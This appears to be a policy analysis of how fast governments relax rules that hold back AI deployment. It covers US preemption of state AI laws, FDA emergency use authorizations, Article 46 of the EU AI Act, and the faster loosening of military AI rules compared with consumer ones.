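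The president could not get a statute, so he issued an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed its evaluation among the steps still stalled in spring 2026. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had rewritten its law in May, dropping many of the testing requirements,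 before any court ruled on the suits against it.

The White House kept asking Congress to act, explicitly citing rivalry. When it published a framework for legislation on 20 March 2026, its AI adviser David Sacks said that 50 different state regimes could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that the bill would be hard to pass because it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. The part of the framework most relevant to deployment said that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

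The bills that followed moved away from that idea:

- A draft from June 2026 by a Republican and a Democrat would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but it left them free to regulate how people use it, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes.
- The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on 23 July, applies only to developers that train very large models. It would block new state duties in three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) and keep state rules for those who deploy and use AI.
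- On 19 November the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version in which any stricter state law would survive.

By then the midterm elections had given Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican partner. Speakers at a panel on 1 December still disagreed over whether there should be a national standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposed even a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

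The 559 days in the table understate how far the US is from relaxing its deployment rules by this route, because a state could still forbid an AI to practise medicine even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

### Where the count starts, and which cases it leaves out

The choice of start date can change a lag by more than a factor of ten. Medicare's telehealth waiver came 4 days after the president's emergency declaration, 46 days after the health secretary's, and 77 days after Chinese authorities first reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019. The shortest count measures how quickly an agency works once the government has decided there is an emergency, while the longest also includes the time the government took to notice it. The longest count is the right one for a forecast that begins with a change in what AI can do, and a researcher would have to fix that rule before looking at the results.

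The choice of end date matters less but can still mislead. The First War Powers Act is usually said to have taken 11 days, but no department could use it until day 20. For Medicare, counting to the waiver of 17 March overstates the delay, because the waiver applied retroactively from 6 March.

Every acute case in the table ended in a relaxation, because historians and lawyers write about the rules that were relaxed and rarely about those that survived. One rule that survived was the US Navy's competitive bidding rule in the First World War. The United States was at war from April 1917 to November 1918, and the Navy negotiated contracts for destroyers and battleships. But it kept buying standard supplies and even small ships by competitive bid, and it invited bids for 110-foot submarine chasers as late as summer 1918. The rule seems to have survived because suppliers could still meet demand,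 so it did little harm. To measure how often crises lead to relaxation, a researcher would have to list the rules that stood in the way at the start of each crisis, then count how many had been relaxed after 30, 90 and 365 days. Nobody appears to have done this.

The text of US regulations is very stable. Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world* cites a 2017 Deloitte analysis that found 67% of the sections in the Code of Federal Regulations had never been edited. Many of those sections must have existed during the attacks of September 2001 and the crash of 2008, though agencies may have temporarily waived some of them.

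Cases that are still open need special treatment. If an average includes only the completed cases, the lag under rivalry is 250 days, from the single example of the Omnibus. The US attempt has to count as well, as a barrier that has stood for at least 559 days. The usual way to combine the two is through the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a barrier still standing will fall. If that chance is constant, the best estimate is the number of barriers that fell divided by the total time they were under pressure:

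hazard rate = 1 / (250 + 559) = 1/809 per day

The average lag is the inverse of this, 809 days or about 27 months, which is more than three times the naive figure. Because only one case is complete, the 95% confidence interval runs from about five months to almost 90 years. The two cases can rule out a typical lag of a few weeks, but they can't narrow the estimate much further.

The chance may also change from year to year. At an event in May 2026, a lawyer from the think tank TechFreedom said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing laws that differ from one another (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). A trade group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. If the lawyer is right, the chance of removing a barrier falls over time, and a barrier that survives the first year of pressure will probably survive the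 second. A shock could suddenly raise that chance again.

### What the collections of emergency rules contain

Researchers can reduce the bias towards famous cases by counting every action of a given type. The pandemic is the only crisis with several such counts, and all those below are from the United States.

Brookings' *Emergency rulemaking in response to COVID-19* counts 85 final rules from March to July 2020 that cited both COVID-19 and the legal exception that lets agencies skip public comment, out of 759 rules published in that time. By their own terms, 79% were temporary: 62 were to expire on a set date or event, and five when the national emergency ended. At least 31 implemented a new statute, the CARES Act relief law of March 2020. Some of the others relaxed the kind of requirement that keeps software from doing a job. For example, agencies dropped the in-person home appraisal and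 eased rules on notarizing documents.

Rules of this kind were a small part of the total. The White House budget office counted about 600 temporary deregulatory or administrative actions, and the health department alone listed 382 in November 2020, when it asked the public which of them to keep. The department's list, which it says is incomplete, includes waivers, guidance and notices of enforcement discretion. It gives the type, title and a summary of each action, but has no column for the date.

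GAO asked 24 large federal agencies in October 2021 how their use of such measures had changed since before the pandemic. All but NASA, which does not regulate the public, had relaxed something. Twenty said they had used waivers or exemptions more often than before, and 15 said the same of changes to enforcement. Twenty-two agencies used guidance more and 19 used case-by-case relief more, but only nine made more use of interim final rules and six of ordinary rulemaking with public comment. Department of Transportation officials said ordinary rulemaking may have been too slow for the pandemic. American Action Forum's *Implications of the Regulatory Relief Executive Order* (2020) likewise judged enforcement discretion the most meaningful part of the president's May 2020 deregulation order, because it would bring relief soonest.

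The survey has weaknesses. Agencies rated themselves, each giving one answer for all of its offices, and "somewhat more often" could mean two extra waivers or two hundred. But GAO also interviewed officials at five agencies about how they had designed the measures. They had drawn on what they knew from earlier emergencies, generally without following a plan. The Small Business Administration waived some credit score requirements because it had done so after Hurricane Sandy, and the Department of Transportation used its experience of Ebola in dealing with new makers of hand sanitizer. Outsiders told the agencies about some of the obstacles. After a professional organization wrote to the president that truck drivers could not get meals, the Department of Transportation let states allow food trucks at motorway rest areas. An agency facing a sudden AI crisis would have fewer precedents to copy,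 but many companies would be ready to tell it which rules were in their way.

Two other sources could help to build a proper dataset. American Action Forum's *COVID-19 Regulation Tracker* sorts federal pandemic actions by type up to September 2021. It draws on the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, so each action has a publication date from which one could calculate a lag. The tracker would miss actions that an agency announced only on its own website. *Unrules*, by Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), covers waivers, exemptions and exceptions in general. They used software to search legal texts for the language of such decisions, and they describe their work as the first systematic empirical study of the subject. The same method might find emergency waivers from before 2020, which nobody has counted.

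None of these collections records the time from the start of the crisis to each change. *Agencies Unbound* (Eyink, Fawell and colleagues, 2022) says that agencies accustomed to slow procedures made significant decisions within days. That fits the dates of the best-known measures if the count starts in mid-March. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, issued its much-criticised memo on enforcement discretion on 26 March, which was 13 days after the national emergency began but 55 days after the end of January.

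### Existing authority or a sudden shock

Relaxation may take days rather than months because officials already have the legal power to act, or because a crisis is frightening enough that legislatures act just as quickly. The cases in the table allow a rough test of these two explanations.

In five of the nine acute cases, officials already had the power they used. The lags in those cases were 1, 4, 11, 46 and about 390 days, with a median of 11. The other four cases needed a new statute and took 18, 20, 46 and 97 days, with a median of 33. Existing authority seems to save a few weeks, but the two groups overlap a lot.

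A sudden shock better distinguishes the fast cases from the slow ones. Eight of the nine acute cases took less than 100 days, the exception being Ukraine's drone scheme. Without a shock, the EU took 250 days and the US had not finished after 559. Existing authority does not make up for the lack of a shock. Utah had that authority and still took seven months to reach its first waiver agreement. These cases suggest that a shock shortens the process from months to weeks, and that existing authority can then shorten it to days.

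How quickly governments relax rules seems to depend less on how severe a crisis is than on how soon the harm will arrive. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but in February 2020 most of those deaths were still in the future, and officials waited. The loss of Russian gas threatened much of German industry, but the shortage would come in winter, so a statute in June was early enough. After Lehman's failure, banks could have collapsed within days. The EU's negotiators faced no crisis, but they still finished before the date when the old rules would have applied. A close race with China has no such date unless a government sets one or a rival does something that voters can see.

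This test probably understates the importance of existing authority, because it includes only rules that officials relaxed or formally tried to relax. GAO's figures on guidance suggest that in an emergency, officials turn first to the rules they can change quickly. They may never try to lift a rule that only Congress or 50 states could change, so its very long lag is left out of the average. The state AI laws in the preemption fight are a visible example. The president could order the Justice Department to challenge them on the day he decided to, but a year later they were still in force, except where a state had rewritten its own.

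## Emergency authorization of products that lack full approval

In the years after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the FDA a standing power to issue *emergency use authorizations* under Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. An authorization temporarily permits the use of a drug, vaccine, test or device that the agency has not approved, or a new use of an approved product. The power already covers AI systems that are medical devices. It is also an obvious model for a law that would let people use other AI systems before they have been fully checked.

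### Section 564 step by step

Before the FDA can authorize anything, a cabinet member normally has to find that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360bbb–3* (2021), the homeland security secretary can make this finding for domestic attacks, the defense secretary for threats to the armed forces, and the health secretary for public health emergencies that could affect national security or Americans abroad. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, the health secretary made such a finding in August 2025 for a potential emergency involving New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh.

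The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations. This declaration is separate from the general public health emergency declared on 31 January 2020, and it can cover one type of product at a time. The secretary issued one for COVID-19 tests on 4 February and another for drugs and vaccines on 27 March.

The FDA can then authorize a product if it makes four findings:

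1. The biological or other agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. It is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Full approval of a new drug requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. For an emergency authorization, the standard is that the product "may be effective", and the FDA considers such studies if they exist but does not require them. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) describes this as a lower statutory bar that gives the agency flexibility. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a history of the power from the Food and Drug Law Institute, contrasts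 it with the strict standard for ordinary approvals. Nobody has put a number on "may be effective". The FDA's 2017 guidance, quoted by Parasidis and colleagues, says only that it means a lower level of evidence.

The two standards can be far apart. Suppose a drug would save 10 lives per 1,000 patients if it works, and its side effects would kill one patient per 1,000 whether it works or not. Giving it to patients saves lives on average as long as the chance that it works is above 10%. An agency that considered only expected benefits and risks could therefore authorize a drug that probably doesn't work, while full approval would require the maker to show that it does.

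The difference is usually smaller for AI devices. Nearly all of them reach the market through the 510(k) process, which compares them with an older product and often requires no clinical trial. The lower standard would matter most for new kinds of AI devices, which have no older product to compare with.

The FDA must also set conditions. Doctors and patients must be told that the product has only an emergency authorization, what its risks are and how much about it is unknown, and patients must be told that they may refuse it. The conditions must also provide for monitoring and reporting adverse events. The agency may restrict who distributes or administers the product and require the collection of further data. An appendix to the FDA's 2017 guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities*, separates required conditions from optional ones. Most of these conditions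 would suit software well, since an AI system can record every case it handles.

An authorization has no fixed end date. It lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The FDA may revoke it if the emergency is over, if the findings that supported it no longer hold, or if public health or safety requires it. After a year, officials must explain to the maker in writing what is preventing full approval. The general public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, but many authorizations stayed in force because the separate declarations under section 564 continued. An AI system authorized this way could also stay in use long after the crisis.

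### Permission came faster than evidence

The FDA's first permissions for COVID-19 products came at very different speeds:

| Product | Permission | Days after 31 January 2020 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Emergency authorization, 4 February 2020 | 4 | Many laboratories could not use it for weeks |
| Antibody tests | Enforcement discretion, 16 March 2020 | 45 | The FDA tightened the policy after 49 days |
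| Hydroxychloroquine | Emergency authorization, 28 March 2020 | 57 | The FDA revoked it after 79 days |
| Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine | Emergency authorization, 11 December 2020 | 315 | Full approval came after another 255 days |

The CDC's test became lawful within days, as CDC's *Information about Emergency Use Authorization for 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Real-Time RT-PCR* (2020) announced to laboratories. Three days later, another CDC notice (2020) warned that public health laboratories would not be ready to test until they had verified the kit on their own premises. The kit failed verification in many laboratories because one component gave unreliable results. The country still had very little testing after the legal delay ended.

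The declaration also created an obstacle. The FDA had generally not enforced its rules against hospitals that used tests they had developed themselves, but in the declared emergency it expected them to get an authorization first. It relaxed that demand on 29 February, 25 days after it had authorized the CDC's kit. An emergency scheme for AI could backfire in the same way if it imposed a formal requirement on in-house tools that regulators now tolerate.

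Developing the vaccine and gathering evidence took almost all of the 315 days between the emergency declaration and the FDA's decision. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November 2020, 294 days after the declaration, and the FDA's review took the remaining 21 days, or about 7% of the total.

The FDA had also asked for more than Section 564's standard that a product "may be effective". It wanted a large trial in which the vaccine prevented at least half of cases, with a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Section 564 sets a minimum, and the agency can demand much more when it expects millions of healthy people to receive a product. It would probably do the same for an AI doctor meant for the whole country.

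The emergency route saved at most the 255 days between authorization and full approval. The companies completed their application for full approval in May 2021, and the FDA approved it 97 days later. Without the emergency route, they would have had a strong reason to apply sooner, and the FDA might have accepted a shorter follow-up.

An AI system that already exists could get through faster than a vaccine, because its maker can test it on stored medical records in days. Rare errors take longer to rule out. If a system makes no serious error in *n* cases, its true rate of such errors is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence:

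upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3/*n*

To show that serious errors happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the maker needs about 30,000 cases without one. A pilot with 100 patients a day would take 300 days to reach that number, but a service with 10,000 patients a day would take three. Having more patients only speeds up the test for errors that are noticed quickly. If the AI chooses the wrong antibiotic, doctors can usually tell within days because the patient isn't recovering. But it may be a year before anyone notices a tumour that the AI missed, however many patients the service has.

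### Two mistakes and how long they lasted

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that President Trump promoted early in the pandemic. The FDA authorized its use from the national stockpile one day after the health secretary's declaration for drugs. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients. The authorization covered only hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

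Results announced on 5 June from RECOVERY, a large British trial, showed that the drug did not reduce deaths. About a quarter of patients died within 28 days whether they received it or not. The FDA revoked its authorization ten days later. The results came 78 days after the trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March, about as long as the authorization lasted. British medical leaders had urged doctors not to give unproven drugs outside trials. In the United States, an authorization could make recruitment harder, since patients who can get a drug outside a trial have less reason to risk getting a placebo.

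A low standard of evidence also makes it harder for an agency to resist political pressure. Officials can tell a president that a legally required trial has not happened, but they have to argue about judgement when a product only has to be possibly effective. An AI company with impressive demonstrations and a friendly government would probably meet the "may be effective" standard easily.

The FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without emergency authorization and so without the four findings, although the tests are often described as another failure of emergency authorization. Under its policy of 16 March 2020, companies only had to check the tests' accuracy themselves, notify the agency and include a warning that it had not reviewed them. Dozens of companies sold tests this way, and some of the tests were poor. On 4 May the FDA gave commercial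 makers ten business days to apply for an authorization and set minimum standards of accuracy.

Even a test that met the new minimum could mislead people. It had to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result to at least 95% of people who had never had the virus. If 500 out of 10,000 people had been infected, a test that just met the minimum would find 450 of them but also give 475 false positives, so a person who tested positive would have about a 49% chance of having had the virus. Someone who took the result as proof of immunity might then take more risks. The head of the FDA's device centre later acknowledged that the March policy had been flawed.

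The two mistakes lasted 79 and 49 days, which is short by the standards of regulation. But the drug reached only patients in hospital, where doctors recorded deaths, and researchers could check an antibody test against stored blood samples. If an AI system gave slightly bad advice to millions of people at home, there might be no comparable trial or sample to expose it.

### AI devices authorized in the pandemic

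The FDA used the same power for several AI devices. COVID-19 can damage the heart, so in May 2020 the FDA authorized ELEFT, software from the company Eko that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had tested the underlying method on more than 50,000 patients, but none of them had COVID-19. Soon afterwards the FDA authorized CLEWICU, which predicts which intensive care patients are about to deteriorate.

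Both emergency authorizations led to products with ordinary permission. CLEWICU got 510(k) clearance in early 2021, less than a year after its authorization. Eko got clearance in 2024 for a version that works with its digital stethoscope. The emergency route brought these companies' products to hospitals between several months and four years earlier, though four years is probably too high because Eko's later product differs from the first.

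In March 2021, FDA authorized the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband for screening people who had no symptoms and had just passed a temperature check, for example at the door of a school. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA authorizes 1st machine learning COVID-19 screening tool*, light sensors picked up the pulse in the arm, and a processor looked for patterns common in COVID-19 patients, such as signs that the blood was clotting too easily. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* called it the first COVID-19 screening device based on machine learning, and specified that trained personnel should operate it and that it could not diagnose an infection.

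The main evidence was a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, 69 of whom were infected. The armband flagged 98.6% of the infected people and cleared 94.5% of the others, and a smaller check in schools gave similar results. But 69 cases are few, and most people screened with the armband would be healthy. If 1% of 10,000 schoolchildren were infected, it would flag about 99 of the 100 infected children along with 545 healthy ones. Twelve days after authorizing the armband, the FDA authorized several home tests for repeated screening without a prescription. These detected the virus itself, so there was probably little need for the armband afterward.

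Each of these devices performed a narrow task, and a person decided what to do with the result. The pandemic therefore set no precedent for an AI that acts in place of a clinician, but it did set a useful one for rapidly improving products. A product with only an emergency authorization doesn't count as an "approved" alternative, so the FDA can authorize a better one without withdrawing the first. In a fast takeoff, it could authorize one AI model after another until one of them received full approval and was available in sufficient supply.

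### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has an emergency exception specifically for AI. The AI Act normally requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before companies sell the system or put it into service. Under Article 46, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the authority that polices products in a member state can allow a specific system to be used there before the assessment is complete. It can do so only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life, health or the environment, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.

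The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. The text does not require the authority to wait out this period before the system goes into use. If someone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorization was justified.

In urgent cases, the police and civil protection services can move even faster, because they may use the system first and request authorization during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard everything it has produced. Discarding a list of possible suspects is simple, but it does not undo an arrest already made from that list.

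Despite the resemblance, Article 46 relaxes much less than section 564:

| | Section 564 | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or potential emergency that involves a harmful agent, usually biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear | Exceptional reasons of security, health, the environment or key assets |
| Who decides | The health secretary and the FDA | A national authority, subject to the Commission |
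| What officials can relax | The standard of evidence | The order of steps: use can come before the full assessment |
| What the product must still meet | The four findings and the FDA's conditions | All the Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| When permission ends | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | After a limited period, while the assessment continues |

A national authority may grant the exception under Article 46 only if it concludes that the system already complies with the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The authority therefore has to judge the same question that the assessment is meant to answer, but sooner and with less documentation.

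The time saved may also be small, because many of these systems do not have to wait for an agency's review. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, carry out the assessment themselves. According to the recitals of the Omnibus regulation, assessment by an outside body currently applies only to biometric systems within that group. For the rest, Article 46 would let a provider postpone completing its own assessment.

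The article doesn't apply to medical AI, because products covered by EU safety laws are eligible only for the exceptions in those laws. The medical device law has an exception that lets a national authority authorize a device in the interest of public health or patient safety.

The Omnibus did not change Article 46 but made it less clear which authority may use it. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. If a chatbot's maker turned it into a high-risk recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the company, but Article 46 refers to authorities acting within a member state. The AI Office gains national authorities' powers under the Act's enforcement chapter, but Article 46 is in a different chapter. Lawyers have time to resolve this, since the duties for stand-alone high-risk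 systems do not start until 2 December 2027.

### Extending the template to AI in general

Section 564 would not help in most of the crises that might make a government want AI quickly. The emergency has to involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, or a disease that such an agent may cause. A recession or a race with China wouldn't qualify. The criteria are broader for the armed forces, because the defense secretary can also act on other agents that put troops in immediate danger. In 2018 the FDA relied on this to authorize freeze-dried plasma for wounded soldiers. Software that helps medics decide which of the wounded need surgery might qualify in the same way, but software that plans the medics' supplies would not, because it isn't a medical product.

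The Healthy Technology Act, the House bill on AI prescribing, would accept an emergency authorization in place of ordinary clearance. In a pandemic, a product aimed at the disease could use that route. The route would not be available in an economic shock, so a new kind of AI prescriber would need a De Novo review, which takes about a year.

Congress could write a broader trigger for emergency authorization, but most professions have no agency that could use it. Nobody approves software that gives legal advice or prepares tax returns, so there is no ordinary standard of evidence to lower and no staff who know how to judge the product. The obstacle for an AI lawyer is the rule that only a licensed person may practise law. A government could abolish that rule for AI overnight, but then it could not set conditions, monitor the product or revoke its authorization, much as with the antibody tests.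 To have those safeguards, it would first have to create an agency like the FDA, and even Utah's small AI office took months to start operating.

The fourth finding would also be hard to apply. Section 564 compares a medical product with approved alternatives, but the alternative to an AI lawyer is a human one. "Available" could mean that human lawyers exist or that an ordinary client can afford one. The finding would almost never be met under the first reading, and would often be met under the second even without an emergency.

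An authorization must also list each disease or condition that the product may be used for, which is a poor fit for a general-purpose model. Suppose a model could handle 200 conditions and the FDA could review them in batches of ten, at 21 days per batch. Reviewing them all would take 420 days, longer than the median De Novo review. The agency could instead authorize the model for a role, such as seeing walk-in patients under a doctor's supervision, and test it on a sample of conditions. This would assume that the model does about as well on conditions outside the sample. Medical licensing rests on the same assumption about people, but AI systems can fail on problems that look easy after succeeding on hard ones.

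Proposals for ordinary AI approval have run into similar objections. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that would review some algorithms before they went on sale. But Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval suits the most advanced AI models poorly because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks can spread, and many actors build and use it. These objections are stronger against an emergency scheme, in which officials would have less evidence and less time. The best reply is that the alternative in a real emergency may be a blanket waiver with no review, which would be worse than even a hurried review with conditions.

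How easily officials can revoke an emergency authorization depends on how the AI reaches its users. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, which is far easier than recalling a drug from thousands of pharmacies. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the company's help. Officials could still make it illegal for hospitals and banks to use the model, but they could not get the copies back. An emergency law for AI could partly solve this problem by covering only models that their makers host and log. It would still be hard to withdraw permission from a hospital that had sent its night staff home because the AI was doing their work.

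## Why military and strategic uses are freed before consumer uses

Section 564 lets the defense secretary trigger emergency powers on broader grounds than the health secretary can. Governments treat AI in general similarly, and tend to lift restrictions on their own military and intelligence uses well before those on products for patients, passengers and households.

Military and strategic uses tend to be freed first only where a rule forbids a use or sets conditions on it. A government can usually remove such a rule sooner if the use is its own. Soldiers still don't always get new AI before everyone else, because an official has to authorize it for military networks. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June partly to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to the national security workforce.

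### One authority over the buyer, the user and the rule

Suppose a hospital and an air force each want to use an AI system that breaks an existing rule. The hospital needs consent from an agency, and perhaps also from a state board. The agency will be blamed if patients die but get little credit if they live. The air force answers to a defence secretary who wants the system, pays for it and may well have written the rule. Most of the delays that make up the legal lag are therefore shorter for the air force.

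The political decision to free military uses of AI is quicker than the decision to free consumer uses because fewer people can refuse. Preparing the change is also quicker, since many limits on military AI are defense department policy, which an official can change with a signature. In the United States, the department doesn't have to consult the public first because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from notice and comment.

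Courts rarely add much delay, because people can sue only if they know about a change and can show that it harms them. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, though the Pentagon says that a human still makes every decision to strike. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, revealed the change in June, so outsiders had no chance to object for about two months. Even people who suspect that a secret program affects them may be unable to challenge it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. Soldiers generally cannot sue the federal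 government for injuries suffered in service, and foreigners harmed in a war have almost no way to sue in American courts.

Rivalry also gives officials a reason to hurry. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads both countries and companies to cut corners on safety. A defence ministry can always cite a rival's program, and outsiders usually can't check the intelligence behind the claim.

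### What the American documents allow

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. These requirements could include the department's own rules on testing, certification, contracting and permission to run software on its networks. If the board decides requests only at its meetings, each would wait about 15 days on average.

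Hegseth also told the department's chief digital and AI officer to have vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release. This is a delivery target and a criterion for choosing suppliers, and it does not make any model lawful after 30 days. The department could already distribute the models through GenAI.mil, which it had launched for its 3 million personnel the month before, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

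Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own come under a separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Three senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and two of them and a third official have to approve it again before troops can use it. But the directive exempts from this review weapons that attack only targets a human has selected, and human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and drones. It doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons, although hacking is one of the fields in which AI has improved fastest. A language model that proposes targets for an officer to approve would probably not need the review either.

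Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It is not clear that anyone has needed it, because a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers, and in both cases the rule had delayed very little.

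The department first issued the directive in 2012, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days (until 3 September) to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes. Like most presidential memoranda, it creates no right enforceable in court, so an outsider could not sue over a missed deadline.

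Ordinary procurement law would make some of these targets very hard to meet, but the department can often avoid it. Congress lets the department sign *other transaction agreements*, which are contracts for research and prototypes that are exempt from most procurement rules. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, aims to award them in 60 to 90 days. In June and July 2025 the department used such agreements to hire OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for up to $200 million each. If the department held a competition at the start and the prototype succeeds, the department can order full production without a second competition. Losing bidders have little recourse, since GAO normally reviews only whether the department was allowed to use such an agreement.

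Hegseth went further in a memo on anti-drone systems, signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing an anti-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials who reject a request have to sign an explanation. If officials don't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval and complete the documents later. At the FDA, by contrast, a delay normally keeps the product off the market. Hegseth could also amend his memo without asking anyone, and in November Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he had done so.

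The anti-drone memo also suggests that who controls a rule matters more than whether the use is military. Hegseth set deadlines for legal reviews and network permissions, which his department controls. For radio frequencies, which it must share with other users, he only asked an official to recommend ways to speed up approvals. Civilian agencies have similar freedom over their own use of AI. Under White House guidance from April 2025, an agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards for a high-impact system by documenting the reasons.

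Staff can also ignore internal rules without a waiver. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. By February the office that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts. The tenets come from a 2021 memo that is not binding in the way a department instruction is, as GAO's Alissa Czyz explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A regulated company that ignored a condition of its licence would take a much bigger risk.

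### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act has never covered most military AI. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. The Act therefore does not delay the deployment of these systems, and a defence ministry would not need the emergency exception in Article 46 to suspend any duties.

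The EU AI Act's exclusion of military uses is weak evidence of how governments behave under pressure, because lawmakers did not adopt it in a hurry. Recital 24 bases the exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the role of international law in military matters.

The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion, so a drone-surveillance program sold to both an army and a police force has to comply with the Act. Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers. A government in a crisis would have an obvious reason to classify borderline uses, such as guarding a power grid, as national security.

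### How consumer rules moved in the same period

Regulators relaxed some consumer rules too. On 6 January 2026, three days before Hegseth's AI strategy, the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions. It no longer intended to enforce device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. But the underlying exemption, which Congress created in 2016, covers only software for health professionals, so software that gives the same advice directly to patients can still count as a device.

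US regulators also made it easier to put driverless vehicles on the road. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. On 24 April 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration extended an exemption program for imported test vehicles to American-built ones. It granted the first of these exemptions to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, 104 days later, on 6 August. Zoox could then demonstrate its vehicles on public roads and offer free rides in Las Vegas, but a commercial service required a different exemption, which by statute covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer.

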